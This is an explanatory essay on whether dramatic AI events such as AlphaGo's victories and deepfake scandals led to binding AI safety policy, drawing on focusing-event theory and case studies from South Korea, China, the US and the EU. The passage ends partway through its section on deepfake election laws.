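# Do dramatic AI capability demonstrations change AI safety policy?

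## Focusing events, policy windows and how to test for them

AI safety policy consists of the laws, regulations and official practices governments use to try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. It includes requirements to test systems before release, report accidents and label synthetic video. Most of it is recent, and much of it came soon after an event that made AI front-page news. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot open to anyone. There were later scandals over people using AI to make fake sexual images of real women and girls.

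Political scientists have studied since the 1980s whether events such as oil spills, plane crashes, floods and school shootings change policy, and they have grown wary of assuming that an event caused the laws that followed it. They call a sudden, relatively rare event a focusing event if it shows actual or possible harm and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. A policy window is the short period in which new policy can pass. Most of the events in this literature killed people or destroyed something, but many of the best-known AI events did neither, so it helps to separate capability demonstrations from incidents. A capability demonstration is a public display or disclosure of something an AI system can do. An incident is an event in which a system, or a person using one, causes harm or breaks a limit set for it.

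### Three streams and a window

The theory begins with John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on his interviews with people working on American health and transport policy. Kingdon borrowed from Cohen, March and Olsen's "garbage can" model, in which an organisation's problems, solutions, participants and occasions for deciding arise separately and come together partly by luck. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, describes the three streams in Kingdon's version.

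The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to think the government should address. Conditions enter it through worsening statistics, complaints about existing programmes, or events. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists draft and revise, often for years before anyone in power has a use for them. Proposals do better if they are workable, affordable and in line with prevailing values. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. The streams run largely independently. A policy window opens when somebody can join a recognised problem to an available proposal while the politics are favourable. Kingdon called people who do this policy entrepreneurs.

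Sponsors of a policy usually have their solution before they find a problem to attach it to. A disaster gives them an occasion to promote it, but if nobody has a proposal ready, the occasion may pass. As Kingdon put it, focusing events need accompaniment.

Kingdon wrote mainly about how issues reach the agenda, but many issues that reach it never become policy. Signé describes a 2015 revision by Herweg and colleagues that splits the process into two windows. In the agenda window, policy entrepreneurs join a problem to a policy and produce a worked-out proposal. In the decision window, they try to get it adopted despite vetoes, the balance of party votes and organised opposition. A burst of hearings on AI is therefore evidence about the agenda window only. Signé also reports a finding by Schiff (2024) that public attention to AI on social media led the attention of American policymakers, but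 only when people discussed its economic side, not its ethics.

### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used the term loosely. A focusing event could be a disaster, a symbol that caught on, or something that happened to a policymaker personally. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist now at North Carolina State University, needed something he could count. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and he narrowed the concept to events that meet these conditions:

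- The event is sudden.
- It is relatively rare.
- One can reasonably call it harmful, or it reveals that harm may come later.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

He called such an event a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will draw or what it will lead to.

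AlphaGo's victory and ChatGPT's release fit the definition well on suddenness and simultaneity, because ministers learned of both from the same news as everyone else. They fit less well on harm, because neither had obvious victims. The definition also admits events that reveal a possible future harm, but that harm should still fall on a particular group, such as the people of one coast or the users of one product. The harms that people read into ChatGPT ranged from cheating in schools to lost jobs to human extinction. Together they would affect nearly everyone, which left no particular group with a reason to organise first. Scandals over deepfakes (synthetic or altered media that realistically show a person doing or saying what they did not) fit far better on harm, because they have identifiable victims, whose parents and fans may campaign for them. They fit less well on rarity once they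 become common.

In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper that revises his own theory, Birkland (2019) adds that a focusing event lies outside the control of the major actors. A protest rally does not qualify, because its organisers can plan it to their advantage. On that reading, an exhibition match that a company arranges or a product launch whose date it picks does not qualify either.

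An AI demonstration can fail most of this definition and still take over the agenda, as COVID-19 did. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) applied the definition to the pandemic and found that it clearly met only the criterion about harm. The pandemic was rare but not sudden, it was global, and American health officials knew of it at least a week before the general public. Yet it dominated both the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record*, and Congress passed eleven laws in response between March and August 2020. The definition is useful for predicting the kind of politics that follows an event, rather than whether the event will take over the agenda.

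Birkland proposes watching for effects for two years after the event, though he concedes that some come and go much faster and others take far longer. Two years suits the US Congress because each Congress lasts that long and bills it hasn't passed by then lapse. The limit is harder to meet for a treaty, or for any law that several governments must negotiate.

### When a technology becomes a symbol

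Kingdon's interviews contain a closer precedent for AlphaGo than any oil spill. In the 1970s, American hospitals were buying CAT scanners, costly new machines that use X-rays to make cross-sectional images of the body. The scanner was a medical advance, but in policy debate it became a symbol of the rising cost of medicine, because it gave people a concrete example of a trend they had already half noticed. Kingdon thought such symbols reinforce something already under way and are seldom the "prime mover in agenda setting".

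By 2019 Birkland wanted to drop symbols from the definition of a focusing event. An event happens at a particular time and place and forces its way onto the agenda, often against the wishes of people who would rather keep it off. Symbols have no such date, since people in policy debates make and spread them all the time, and one takes hold because it fits a story people are already telling. Birkland also objects to other scholars listing scientific breakthroughs alongside disasters as unexpected events, because technological changes may look sudden but tend to build over time.

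AlphaGo falls partly on each side of this line. Its victory had a date and a place, Seoul, as an earthquake does, but its political effects should be more like the scanner's. In Birkland's account, advocates present a disaster as a policy failure and argue that their preferred rule would have prevented it or reduced the damage. Nobody could argue this about AlphaGo, because no missing regulation had allowed it to win. A science ministry could therefore take the victory as a reason to spend on research, and a safety advocate could take it as a warning.

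The distinction is less firm than it looks, though, because Birkland argues that very large events also become symbols whose meaning is disputed. He once assumed that a disaster makes its own causes clear, but he now calls that view incomplete at best. The attacks of September 11, 2001 exposed weak airport screening and cockpit doors that anyone could breach, and Congress dealt with both. But the most immediate legislative result was the Patriot Act, many of whose provisions the political right had wanted for years. The official commission on the attacks reported only in 2004, long after the main laws had passed. After the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School, people blamed everything from guns to video games to careless parents. Congress chose tougher penalties and money for school security. Birkland explains that Congress could actually legislate on these, whereas the constitution, the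 gun lobby and local control of schools ruled out most other responses. So even when an event has real victims, the law that follows may reflect the legislature's powers and the proposals already available more than the event's causes.

### How attention fades

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) predates Kingdon's theory and helps explain why policy windows close quickly. It argues that public concern with most domestic problems in the United States goes through a five-stage issue-attention cycle. First, a bad condition exists, but only experts and interest groups worry about it. Second, a dramatic series of events alarms the public, who are also very confident that the problem can be fixed quickly. Third, more and more people realise what they would have to give up to fix it, and that many people benefit from the arrangements that cause it. Fourth, interest declines as some people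 get discouraged, others get bored, and a newer problem takes its place. Fifth, the issue stays in the background, with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs thought only some problems go through the issue-attention cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and lack lasting excitement. Deepfake abuse fits this description closely. General fears about AI fit it less well, because AI has kept generating new excitement.

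Downs thought the cycle could still have lasting effects, because governments create agencies and programmes while interest is high and these "almost always persist" after the public has moved on. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, found that government reorganisation does peak during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. The claim about persistence is more doubtful. Downs's own example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran President Johnson's War on Poverty. Congress replaced it with another agency in 1975 and abolished the successor in 1981, though several of its programmes survived elsewhere. One therefore has to check whether a rule survived as well as whether it passed.

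### What usually follows an event

Most of the evidence above comes from famous disasters, which is a problem because scholars rarely write about disasters that didn't change policy. Birkland admits that scholars, himself included, may be choosing their cases by the outcome.

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by studying 85 countries regardless of whether anything memorable had happened there. Under a United Nations agreement, governments had scored their own progress on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The study compared the change in those scores between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number and severity of natural hazards each country had suffered in the earlier period, relative to its own history. If disasters drive reform, the harder-hit countries should have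 improved more, but the relationship was very weak and slightly negative. This held across different measures of severity and after allowing for income and starting scores. Sixty-three of the countries reported progress anyway. The scores are self-reported, and an average over 22 activities could hide one strong new law. Still, this is the best evidence that disasters don't usually lead to more policy change than would otherwise occur.

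*Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?* (Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold, 2024) compared changes of approach in Swiss flood regulations from 1848 to 2020 with the record of major floods. It found that a large flood was necessary for a fundamental change but not sufficient. Change also required a coalition of officials and interest groups that already favoured it and was either dominant or strengthened by the flood. Attention in the press and in parliament mattered less, so counting headlines may be a poor way to measure ChatGPT's effect on policy. Similarly, in a theoretical model of climate politics by Galanis (2026), disasters can raise concern about the climate and still reduce the policy that governments produce.

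DeLeo and colleagues stress that a new law after an event does not show that anyone learned from it. In many such laws, they note, legislators give existing programmes more money without asking whether they work. The eleven pandemic laws mostly provided relief or loosened the terms of existing programmes, and none was meant to prevent the next pandemic.

An AI scandal that changes nothing on its own might still help change policy as more scandals accumulate. Kingdon saw a similar pattern in his transport interviews, where every mention of aviation accidents came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego and a DC-10 crash in Chicago within months of each other. O'Donovan (2017), in *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change*, tested the idea on American states that adopted policies to buy out flood-prone land. She argued that accumulated events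 matter more than the rarity of any one of them, but her results are more modest. They support the classic view that a single event can be a trigger, and an exploratory finding adds that the accumulation of events over the preceding three years also matters. DeLeo and colleagues cite her for the stronger claim that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, which her findings don't establish.

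Repetition might also wear people out. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) compares Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Interest was significantly lower both during and after the pandemic. The proposed explanation is that a flood of information, misinformation and polarisation has numbed the public to such stories. This is possible, but the search figures cannot confirm it, because six storms per period is a small sample and storms differ in whom they hit and how badly. Searches also do not measure legislative change. This paper and O'Donovan's could both be right if officials keep learning from repeated disasters while the public loses interest. If so, an AI event in 2026 may draw less public attention than a similar one in 2016, but legislators may be better prepared for it.

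### Four questions for an AI event

All this suggests a test simple enough to apply to very different countries and events:

1. Did attention rise?
2. Did proposals predate the event?
3. Did a government adopt a binding rule within two years?
4. Does that rule still protect safety today?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the policy window was successful and produced durable safety regulation, meaning binding, enforceable rules to prevent harm from AI that remain in force. Funding, national strategies and voluntary pledges do not count. This definition is deliberately strict. Funding for AI research may be good policy, and some of it may pay for safety work, but it doesn't require developers to do anything. Counting it as safety policy would make almost every AI milestone look like a success.

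The question about earlier proposals is the hardest to interpret. On Kingdon's theory, an earlier proposal is a good sign that the event mattered, because policy entrepreneurs need a proposal ready when a window opens. But it also raises the chance that the law was coming anyway and the event is wrongly credited with it. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing where the proposal stood the day before the event. If it had been stuck for years and then moved, the event probably mattered. If a government had already published a draft and kept to its timetable, the event influenced at most the changes to the text.

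However the questions are worded, there is a risk of selection bias, because a list of AI events that people still remember will lean towards those that had consequences. Including impressive breakthroughs that led to little policy, and counting them as evidence, partly corrects for this. Some slow but real responses will also miss the two-year limit, and it is better to record them as late than to extend the limit.

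Three older cases show how the questions work.

The *Exxon Valdez* spill is the one case that passes the test. On March 24, 1989, the tanker hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Television showed oiled birds in a pristine wilderness. Environmental groups appeared before Congress more often than before and named the ship, while oil companies appeared less often and spoke of spills in general. Proposals for legislation on oil spill cleanups already existed, and by Birkland's account the spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock over them. Congress had even set up a trust fund for spills in 1986 without authorising anyone to use it. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990, seventeen months after the accident. It required double hulls on new tankers, raised shipowners' liability and made them plan for spills, and it is still in force.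 After so long a deadlock, the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. But two more tanker accidents, off California in February 1990 and off Texas that June, added to the pressure while Congress was still working on the bill.

Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979, drew enormous attention. The accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one, so the industry's representatives could readily go to Congress and argue that the backup systems had worked, which the oil companies could not do. Birkland cites Baumgartner and Jones, who found the civilian nuclear option dead "for all practical purposes" by 1974, although many people believe the accident ended the building of nuclear plants in America. Congress had also decided by 1974 to replace the old promotional agency with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Birkland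 concludes that the accident had less concrete results than the oil spill, in a field already highly polarised. That seems right for Congress but too harsh overall, because in August 1980 the Commission adopted a rule that made workable emergency plans for the surrounding area a condition of a plant's licence. The rule was still on the books more than forty years later. A study that counts only statutes would miss it, and could easily miss changes in AI policy too, because regulators and ministries can issue binding rules without a new law.

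Dolly is the closest of the three to an AI demonstration. In February 1997 scientists near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned a sheep from a cell of an adult animal. Nobody was hurt, but the news alarmed people because it suggested that someone might do the same with a human being, and attention rose around the world within days. Germany had already banned the cloning of human embryos in 1990. Within two weeks of the announcement, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning. California passed a five-year moratorium in 1997 and made it permanent in 2002. In January 1998 nineteen European countries signed a protocol against cloning human beings, which took effect in 2001 and binds the states that ratified it.

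A demonstration without victims can therefore lead to binding rules that last, and anyone who argues that AI milestones fail to change policy because they have no victims has to account for Dolly. The most likely explanation is Downs's third stage, when people realise who would lose from a policy. Hardly anyone stood to lose from a ban on cloned babies. The US Congress never passed a ban, however. The House of Representatives voted for one in 2001 and again in 2003, but both bills would also have outlawed cloning embryos for medical research, which scientists, patients' groups and biotechnology companies wanted to keep, and the Senate did not agree. Most AI demonstrations resemble the dispute over research cloning, because companies and users already benefit from the ability demonstrated, or expect to soon.

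## AlphaGo, 2016 to 2017: research funding and national plans

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, developed AlphaGo to play it. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and DeepMind announced the result the following January. AlphaGo then played Lee Sedol in Seoul from March 9 to 15, 2016, in a five-game match for a $1 million prize. It won every game except the fourth. Every game ended in a resignation, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, and DeepMind promised the prize money to charities.

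South Korea's president pledged a large research fund two days after the last game of AlphaGo's 2016 match, and China published a national AI plan in 2017, eight weeks after AlphaGo beat the country's best player. People often cite both as proof that a demonstration can influence government policy. AlphaGo probably affected some funding, but officials were already preparing much of this policy, and almost none of it restricted what anyone could do with AI.

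### Why the defeat mattered in South Korea

The result surprised Go experts. Go has far more possible moves than chess, at which a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and most observers expected humans to stay ahead at Go for some time. In February 2016, *AlphaGo's Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Ahn and Chu, 2016), a report for a South Korean software policy institute, warned that computers might overtake humans sooner than people thought. But Hyung Gu Lynn, writing when Lee was 2–0 down, noted that top professionals, including Lee, had been confident of an overwhelming human victory.

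Lee was also a national figure in South Korea, where Go is a source of cultural pride, and he had been the dominant player of the previous decade. Korea Exposé's *AlphaGo and Our Future* describes his loss as the point when AI became personal for Koreans, who until then had known it mostly from films.

The timing also helped. In January 2016 the World Economic Forum at Davos popularised the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a loose name for the economic changes expected from AI, robots and connected devices. *"AlphaGo Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society* (Maeng, 2018) examines how the Korean media used this phrase together with "AlphaGo shock". Maeng argues that both terms were ambiguous enough for people with different aims to misunderstand one another in useful ways, and that these people used the terms to expand discussions of AI that were already under way. Kingdon thought much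 the same about the CAT scanner.

Attention to AI almost certainly rose after the match. *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies* (Sung and Hwang, 2017) credits the match with making terms such as "artificial intelligence" familiar to the general public. But the public's worries were mainly economic. By 2017, Korea Exposé reported, nearly nine in ten South Koreans expected the Fourth Industrial Revolution to shrink the job market, and 76% feared that technological change threatened their jobs. Newspapers worried about falling behind. *The AlphaGo shock*, a Korea JoongAng Daily editorial from the day after the match, did call on the government to change the law, but the aim was to speed up investment in research.

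### How much of the trillion won was new

On March 17, 2016, South Korean President Park Geun-hye announced that the government would spend 1 trillion won (then roughly $850 million) on AI by 2020. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*, citing *Nature*, quoted her calling the country "ironically lucky" to have learned the importance of AI before it was too late. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reported that she also set up a council to reform the country's research and development.

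The headline figure of 1 trillion won overstates the change. The government had already budgeted 138.8 billion won for AI in 2016, the first of the five years. That left 861.2 billion won for the other four, or about 215 billion a year if ministries spread it evenly, and *Nature* accordingly reported a 55% rise in annual funding. Five years of spending at the 2016 level would have cost 694 billion won, so the pledge added about 306 billion, less than a third of the headline figure. Even this probably overstates AlphaGo's effect, because it assumes that AI budgets would not otherwise have grown.

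They would probably have grown anyway. On March 14, with one game left, South Korea's trade ministry met experts from companies and universities to discuss AI. ETNews's *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* reported that the ministry planned to raise its annual research funding for robots, self-driving cars and drones from 13 billion to 20 billion won, and to ease regulations drastically. The science ministry had decided to "speed up" its work on what it called an intelligent information society, including support for a private AI research institute that it expected to open in the first half of 2016. On March 17, the institute was central to the president's response to AlphaGo.

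Specialists also had proposals ready. *Trend Analysis and National Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, 2016) recommended better coordination of AI policy, long-term basic research, help with commercialisation, legal changes to promote research, and more training. The journal received the paper on February 15, more than three weeks before the first game. The science ministry had been making bold claims about AI since at least May 2013, when it predicted in a press release that the country's quiz champion would be a computer by 2017.

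Some evidence points the other way. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, said in the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* in 2017 that investing in AI had become a popular government catchphrase after the match, and that officials had paid it little attention before. *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?*, by two World Bank staff members, similarly describes the science ministry's strategy as a response to soaring public attention. These accounts are compatible with the earlier plans, since a ministry can have a programme that gets little attention outside it. AlphaGo probably made the programme larger and faster and gave it the president's backing, but it is hard to find anything in the programme that officials or specialists had not already proposed.

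In May 2016 a committee under the prime minister added AI to the government's list of strategic industries, with plans to commercialise language and vision technology by 2018 and to use AI at the Pyeongchang Winter Olympics, according to ETNews. In August another government council approved a 768 billion won AI project, which probably included some of the money pledged in March. Lee Dong-wook, of the state institute that evaluates research spending, reports that ministries and companies then competed fiercely for the funds, and that some relabelled existing projects as AI. Official figures for AI spending after 2016 may therefore overstate both how much research changed and how much of the change was due to AlphaGo.

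### What became of the institute and the master plan

Samsung, LG Electronics, SK Telecom, KT, Naver and Hyundai Motor agreed to found the research institute and contribute about 3 billion won each, according to Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea*. The government would then pay for its core projects. The ministry expected the institute to be the "pivot" of the nation's AI research. It opened in October 2016, a few months late, according to a timeline by the Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRi). It seems to survive as the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI), which BounceWatch's company directory entry, *AIRI*, lists as a start-up with 14 employees that works on financial services and conversational characters. Neither the institute's planned role nor the work listed in the directory visibly involved safety.

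The master plan had a better chance of addressing safety. In the spring of 2016 the government had promised a strategy that would cover AI's wider effects on society as well as the industry. Its ministries published the plan on December 27, 2016, eighteen days after the National Assembly impeached President Park over an unrelated corruption scandal. Her successor, Moon Jae-in, set up a presidential committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution in 2017 to carry it out. Downs would have predicted this, because governments tend to keep the programmes and committees they create while interest is high.

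One of the plan's main tasks was to build an ethical and legal framework for AI. SPRi's *A Study of Legislation for the Intelligent Information Society* (2017) listed lost jobs and threats to safety among the possible harms, reviewed what other governments were doing and suggested improvements to Korean law. The guidelines that the science ministry and two partner bodies issued in 2018, however, were voluntary. They asked developers, providers and users of AI to respect four ethical principles: publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency.

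Growth remained the priority under Moon. His government published its own plan for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in November 2017. In the Japanese translation from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, the plan's tasks fill 39 pages. Of these, 21 cover projects to apply AI across the economy and public services, five cover adapting to social change, and the rest cover research and industrial infrastructure. Page counts are only a rough guide to the government's priorities, and some of the projects may have had safety benefits. But another set of national ethical standards, issued in December 2020, had the same emphasis. The ministries behind it wanted companies to regulate themselves and said they wished to avoid constraining research or industrial growth.

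Members of the National Assembly also introduced several AI bills after the match, but most aimed mainly to promote the industry, and all of them lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2020. A framework act that year wrote the four ethical principles into law, but it came more than four years after the match and set them out as principles for ethics policy. The country's AI Basic Act came only after ChatGPT. South Korea's response to AlphaGo fails the four-question test at the third question, because attention rose and proposals existed but no binding safety rule followed within two years.

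A safety proposal, though a weak one, already existed when the policy window opened in March 2016. The government had drafted a Robot Ethics Charter in 2007, and a law on intelligent robots gave it a mandate to adopt one, but the draft went unused for a decade. In 2018 a group of scholars revised it and tried to use the excitement about the Fourth Industrial Revolution to get it adopted, as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do. They failed, and the charter was still a draft years later. The proposal was weak because a charter of this kind would not have bound anyone. But ministries also had industrial uses for the public's interest in AI, and no organised group had suffered a harm that the charter would have prevented.

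A later scandal in South Korea did lead to enforcement. In December 2020 ScatterLab, a South Korean start-up, released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a female college student. It attracted hundreds of thousands of users within a month and then made discriminatory remarks and disclosed personal data. ScatterLab had trained it on private conversations that users of its other services had not properly agreed to share. The privacy regulator opened an investigation in January 2021 and by April had fined the company and ordered it to change its practices. The regulator could act this quickly because the data protection law already existed and identifiable people had a complaint under it, whereas AlphaGo had broken no law and wronged no one.

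The government continued to use AlphaGo as a symbol, and by 2019 the match stood for a promising technology in which the country should invest. The Government of the Republic of Korea's *Korea National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2019* (2019) begins with a presidential message about an elderly man who collapsed at home and called out to an AI speaker, which alerted the rescue service. The message then describes AlphaGo's defeat of Lee, more than three years earlier, as perhaps only the beginning.

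### China's plan and the "Sputnik moment"

An improved version of AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, in Wuzhen, China, between May 23 and May 27, 2017. On July 20 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan aimed for China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan.

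Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, linked these events in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). He called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked Americans and led Congress to create NASA and spend heavily on science. The label has remained popular, and in January 2025 commentators applied it to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that alarmed Americans.

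The Ke Jie match cannot have started the plan. The State Council signed it on July 8, six weeks after the last game, and a plan that assigns work to many ministries takes far longer than that to draft. The State Council had already made AI a priority of its "Internet Plus" programme for spreading digital technology through the economy in July 2015, before AlphaGo had beaten any professional. In May 2016, a year before the Ke Jie match, the National Development and Reform Commission (the main economic planning agency) and other ministries issued a three-year AI action plan, listed in SPRi's timeline, under the same programme.

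The content of the 2017 plan also predates the match. In December 2016 Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and senior member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, published an outline of what he called AI 2.0. It focused on learning from big data, collective intelligence, combining text with images and sound, systems that join humans and machines, and autonomous machines. The State Council's plan includes all five as research priorities. In March 2017 Premier Li Keqiang included AI in his annual report to the legislature for the first time.

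The Chinese authorities stopped broadcasters and websites from showing the match live, perhaps because Google, whose search engine China blocks, had organised it. This suggests that the government was not trying to use the shock of the match to rally the country.

The claim is more plausible for the earlier match in Seoul. According to Kai-Fu Lee, more than 280 million people in China watched it. In July 2017 *The New York Times* reported that two professors who advised the Chinese government on AI compared the match's effect on officials to that of Sputnik. This is fairly direct evidence, though it comes from two people who had reasons to welcome the new priority given to AI. The timing also fits, since most of the documents above date from after March 2016, but the 2015 directive had already committed the government to an AI programme.

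American policy was another influence. In October 2016 the White House published a report on the future of AI and a strategic plan for research. Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania argued in *Foreign Policy* in September 2017 that Beijing had borrowed much of its plan from these documents. Chinese officials could have been reacting to AlphaGo, to the American documents, or to the commercial success of AI in both countries, and there is no good way to separate the three. One can say only that the Seoul match probably raised the priority of work that had already begun.

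The Chinese plan contained more about safety than one might expect from an industrial strategy. The State Council acknowledged that AI could disrupt employment, invade privacy and upset legal and ethical norms. It called for initial ethical norms and policies in some areas of AI by 2020. By 2025 China was to have its first AI laws and regulations and be able to assess and control security risks, and by 2030 it was to have a more complete legal system. The council also called for research on who should be liable when AI causes harm, ways to trace responsibility, and supervision of both the design and use of algorithms.

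The plan placed no binding requirements on developers in 2017, so it does not count as durable safety regulation. But it showed ministries that the leadership expected rules, which Seoul's master plan did less clearly. China's first binding rules on AI came later, mostly from online content regulators, who had their own concerns about false news and fabricated video.

### What American officials wrote about events

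The White House plan of October 2016 also addressed safety. Its seven strategies for federal research, which SPRi lists in its timeline, included making AI systems safe and secure and understanding their ethical, legal and social implications. These strategies set priorities for public spending and imposed no requirements on companies. The plan appeared seven months after the match in Seoul, so the match could have influenced it, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

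Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, made a more systematic study of what moved American officials. He analysed 63 strategic documents on AI from January 2016 to December 2020 that the federal government had selected for its AI website. They included strategies, technical reports, budgets and statements of ethical principles, and came to about 2,300 pages. In each paragraph, he marked any mention of a policy problem, a solution, a way of framing the issue or a focusing event. He used "focusing event" more loosely than Birkland, so that gradual technical advances could count.

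He sorted events into "traditional" and "transformative" ones. Traditional events were those that officials would notice if they cared mostly about growth and national power, such as technical advances, military developments, adoption by industry, warnings by experts, and victories in games. Transformative events were protests, scandals and disasters, which point towards social and ethical harm. Forty of the 63 documents mentioned at least one traditional event, but only 10 mentioned a transformative one. Nearly 96% of the events that officials mentioned were traditional.

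Schiff's finding that American officials paid minimal attention to focusing events applies only to events that raised social and ethical concerns. By 2020 the press had covered biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests, sexist hiring software and self-driving car crashes, but very little of this appears in these documents. Officials did use AlphaGo as a measure of AI progress. In January 2019, for example, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence cited chess and Go as tasks at which AI could exceed human ability.

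Still, events of any kind played a small part. Schiff marked 274 mentions of them, against 4,689 mentions of problems and 5,155 of solutions. The most common "problem" was how to realise the benefits of AI. The four most common solutions, which made up 53% of the total, were cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training for skilled workers. Ethics came up in 57 of the documents but was the main theme of only 12, while innovation was the main theme of 40. Officials often treated ethical safeguards as a way to win public trust, so that more people would adopt AI.

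The study has limits. Schiff coded everything alone, the documents come almost entirely from the executive branch, and a government chooses what to put on its website. Strategy documents are a natural place to discuss growth, and Schiff concedes that scandals might have influenced Congress or the public without appearing in one. Officials may also leave out the events that moved them. Still, the pattern across more than a dozen sectors of government is hard to explain if scandals were driving federal AI policy. Congress also passed no binding safety law for AI in general during the period.

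### Europe's robotics resolution and AI strategy

The European Parliament came closer than any of these governments to proposing regulation. In a resolution adopted on February 16, 2017, it asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose rules on liability for damage caused by robots. It also suggested an EU agency for robotics and AI, a register of advanced robots and a code of conduct for engineers. The resolution does not mention AlphaGo, though it opens with references to Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek, the Czech writer whose play introduced the word "robot".

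The Parliament's legal affairs committee had set up a working group on robotics in January 2015, fourteen months before the Seoul match. Its rapporteur, Mady Delvaux, published a draft in May 2016, two months after the match. She could have used AlphaGo as an example but had little reason to, because she was mainly concerned with machines that could injure people or take their jobs, and a program that wins at Go illustrates neither well. The resolution did not bind the Commission, which proposed no general law on robots in the next two years.

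The European Commission published its own AI strategy in April 2018, which EU leaders had requested the previous October. Its main argument was that Europe was behind in private AI investment, which it estimated at €2.4 billion to €3.2 billion in 2016, against at least €6.5 billion in Asia and €12.1 billion in North America. The Commission promised to raise EU funding for AI research by about 70%, to €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020, and to draw up ethics guidelines. An expert group published these voluntary guidelines in April 2019.

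In April 2016, six weeks after Lee's last game, the EU did adopt one binding law that affects AI, the General Data Protection Regulation. The regulation, which took effect in May 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a computer makes alone. It did not originate with AlphaGo, since the Commission had proposed it in January 2012 and the EU had had a similar rule on automated decisions since 1995.

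## The first deepfake laws, 2017 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, several American states, South Korea and China adopted binding rules on deepfakes. AlphaGo's victories had not led to binding rules. Face-swapping software was much less impressive than AlphaGo, but people used it to hurt others almost as soon as they had it.

According to Masters of Media's *The Worrisome Biometrics* (2019), deepfakes first appeared in late 2017, when a Reddit user called "Deepfakes" put famous actresses' faces onto performers in pornographic videos. The usual program learned from hundreds of pictures of two people. One part reduced any picture of either person to a compact description of pose and expression, and two other parts, one for each person, learned to redraw a face from that description. To make a swap, the user fed in frames of the performer and had the program redraw them with the part trained on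 the actress. In early 2018 an application called FakeApp let people do this without writing code. By September 2019 the Dutch company Deeptrace had counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% as pornography made without consent.

A woman in such a video has an obvious complaint, and older laws almost cover it. Many countries already punish fraud, defamation and the sharing of private sexual images, so a legislature may only need to extend these laws to fake images.

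Virginia covered deepfakes with a small change to an existing law. Since 2014 the state had banned sharing nude images of another person in order to coerce, harass or intimidate them. A defendant could argue that a deepfake was not a nude image of the victim, because the body belonged to somebody else. The amendment extended "another person" to anyone whose image was used to make the picture and who is recognisable in it, according to Plural Policy's legislative tracking page, *HB 2678* (2019). A delegate introduced the bill on January 14, 2019, and the governor signed it on March 18. From July 1 offenders faced up to 12 months in prison and a $2,500 fine, as The Next Web (2019) reported. Sexual deepfakes had been spreading for more than a year, and no single scandal seems to have prompted the bill.

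### The Pelosi video and American election laws

Texas passed the first state law on deepfakes in elections, which Senator Bryan Hughes introduced in February 2019. The law made it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The penalty is up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $4,000, or both. In *S.B. 751* (2019), an analysis from that March by the Texas Senate Research Center, Hughes's reasons for the bill don't include any incident. He thought the constitution would probably not allow a complete ban on the technology, so he limited the bill to what he saw as its greatest potential threat.

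On May 22, 2019, a website called Politics WatchDog posted a clip on Facebook in which Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, seemed to slur her words. Nichols (2019), in *After doctored Pelosi video, expert warns of unchecked 'misinformation campaigns'*, reported that it had 2.8 million views by the following Monday. Hany Farid, a forensics expert at Berkeley, told Nichols the clip was a low-tech manipulation. Somebody had slowed down real footage and probably adjusted the sound, without using AI.

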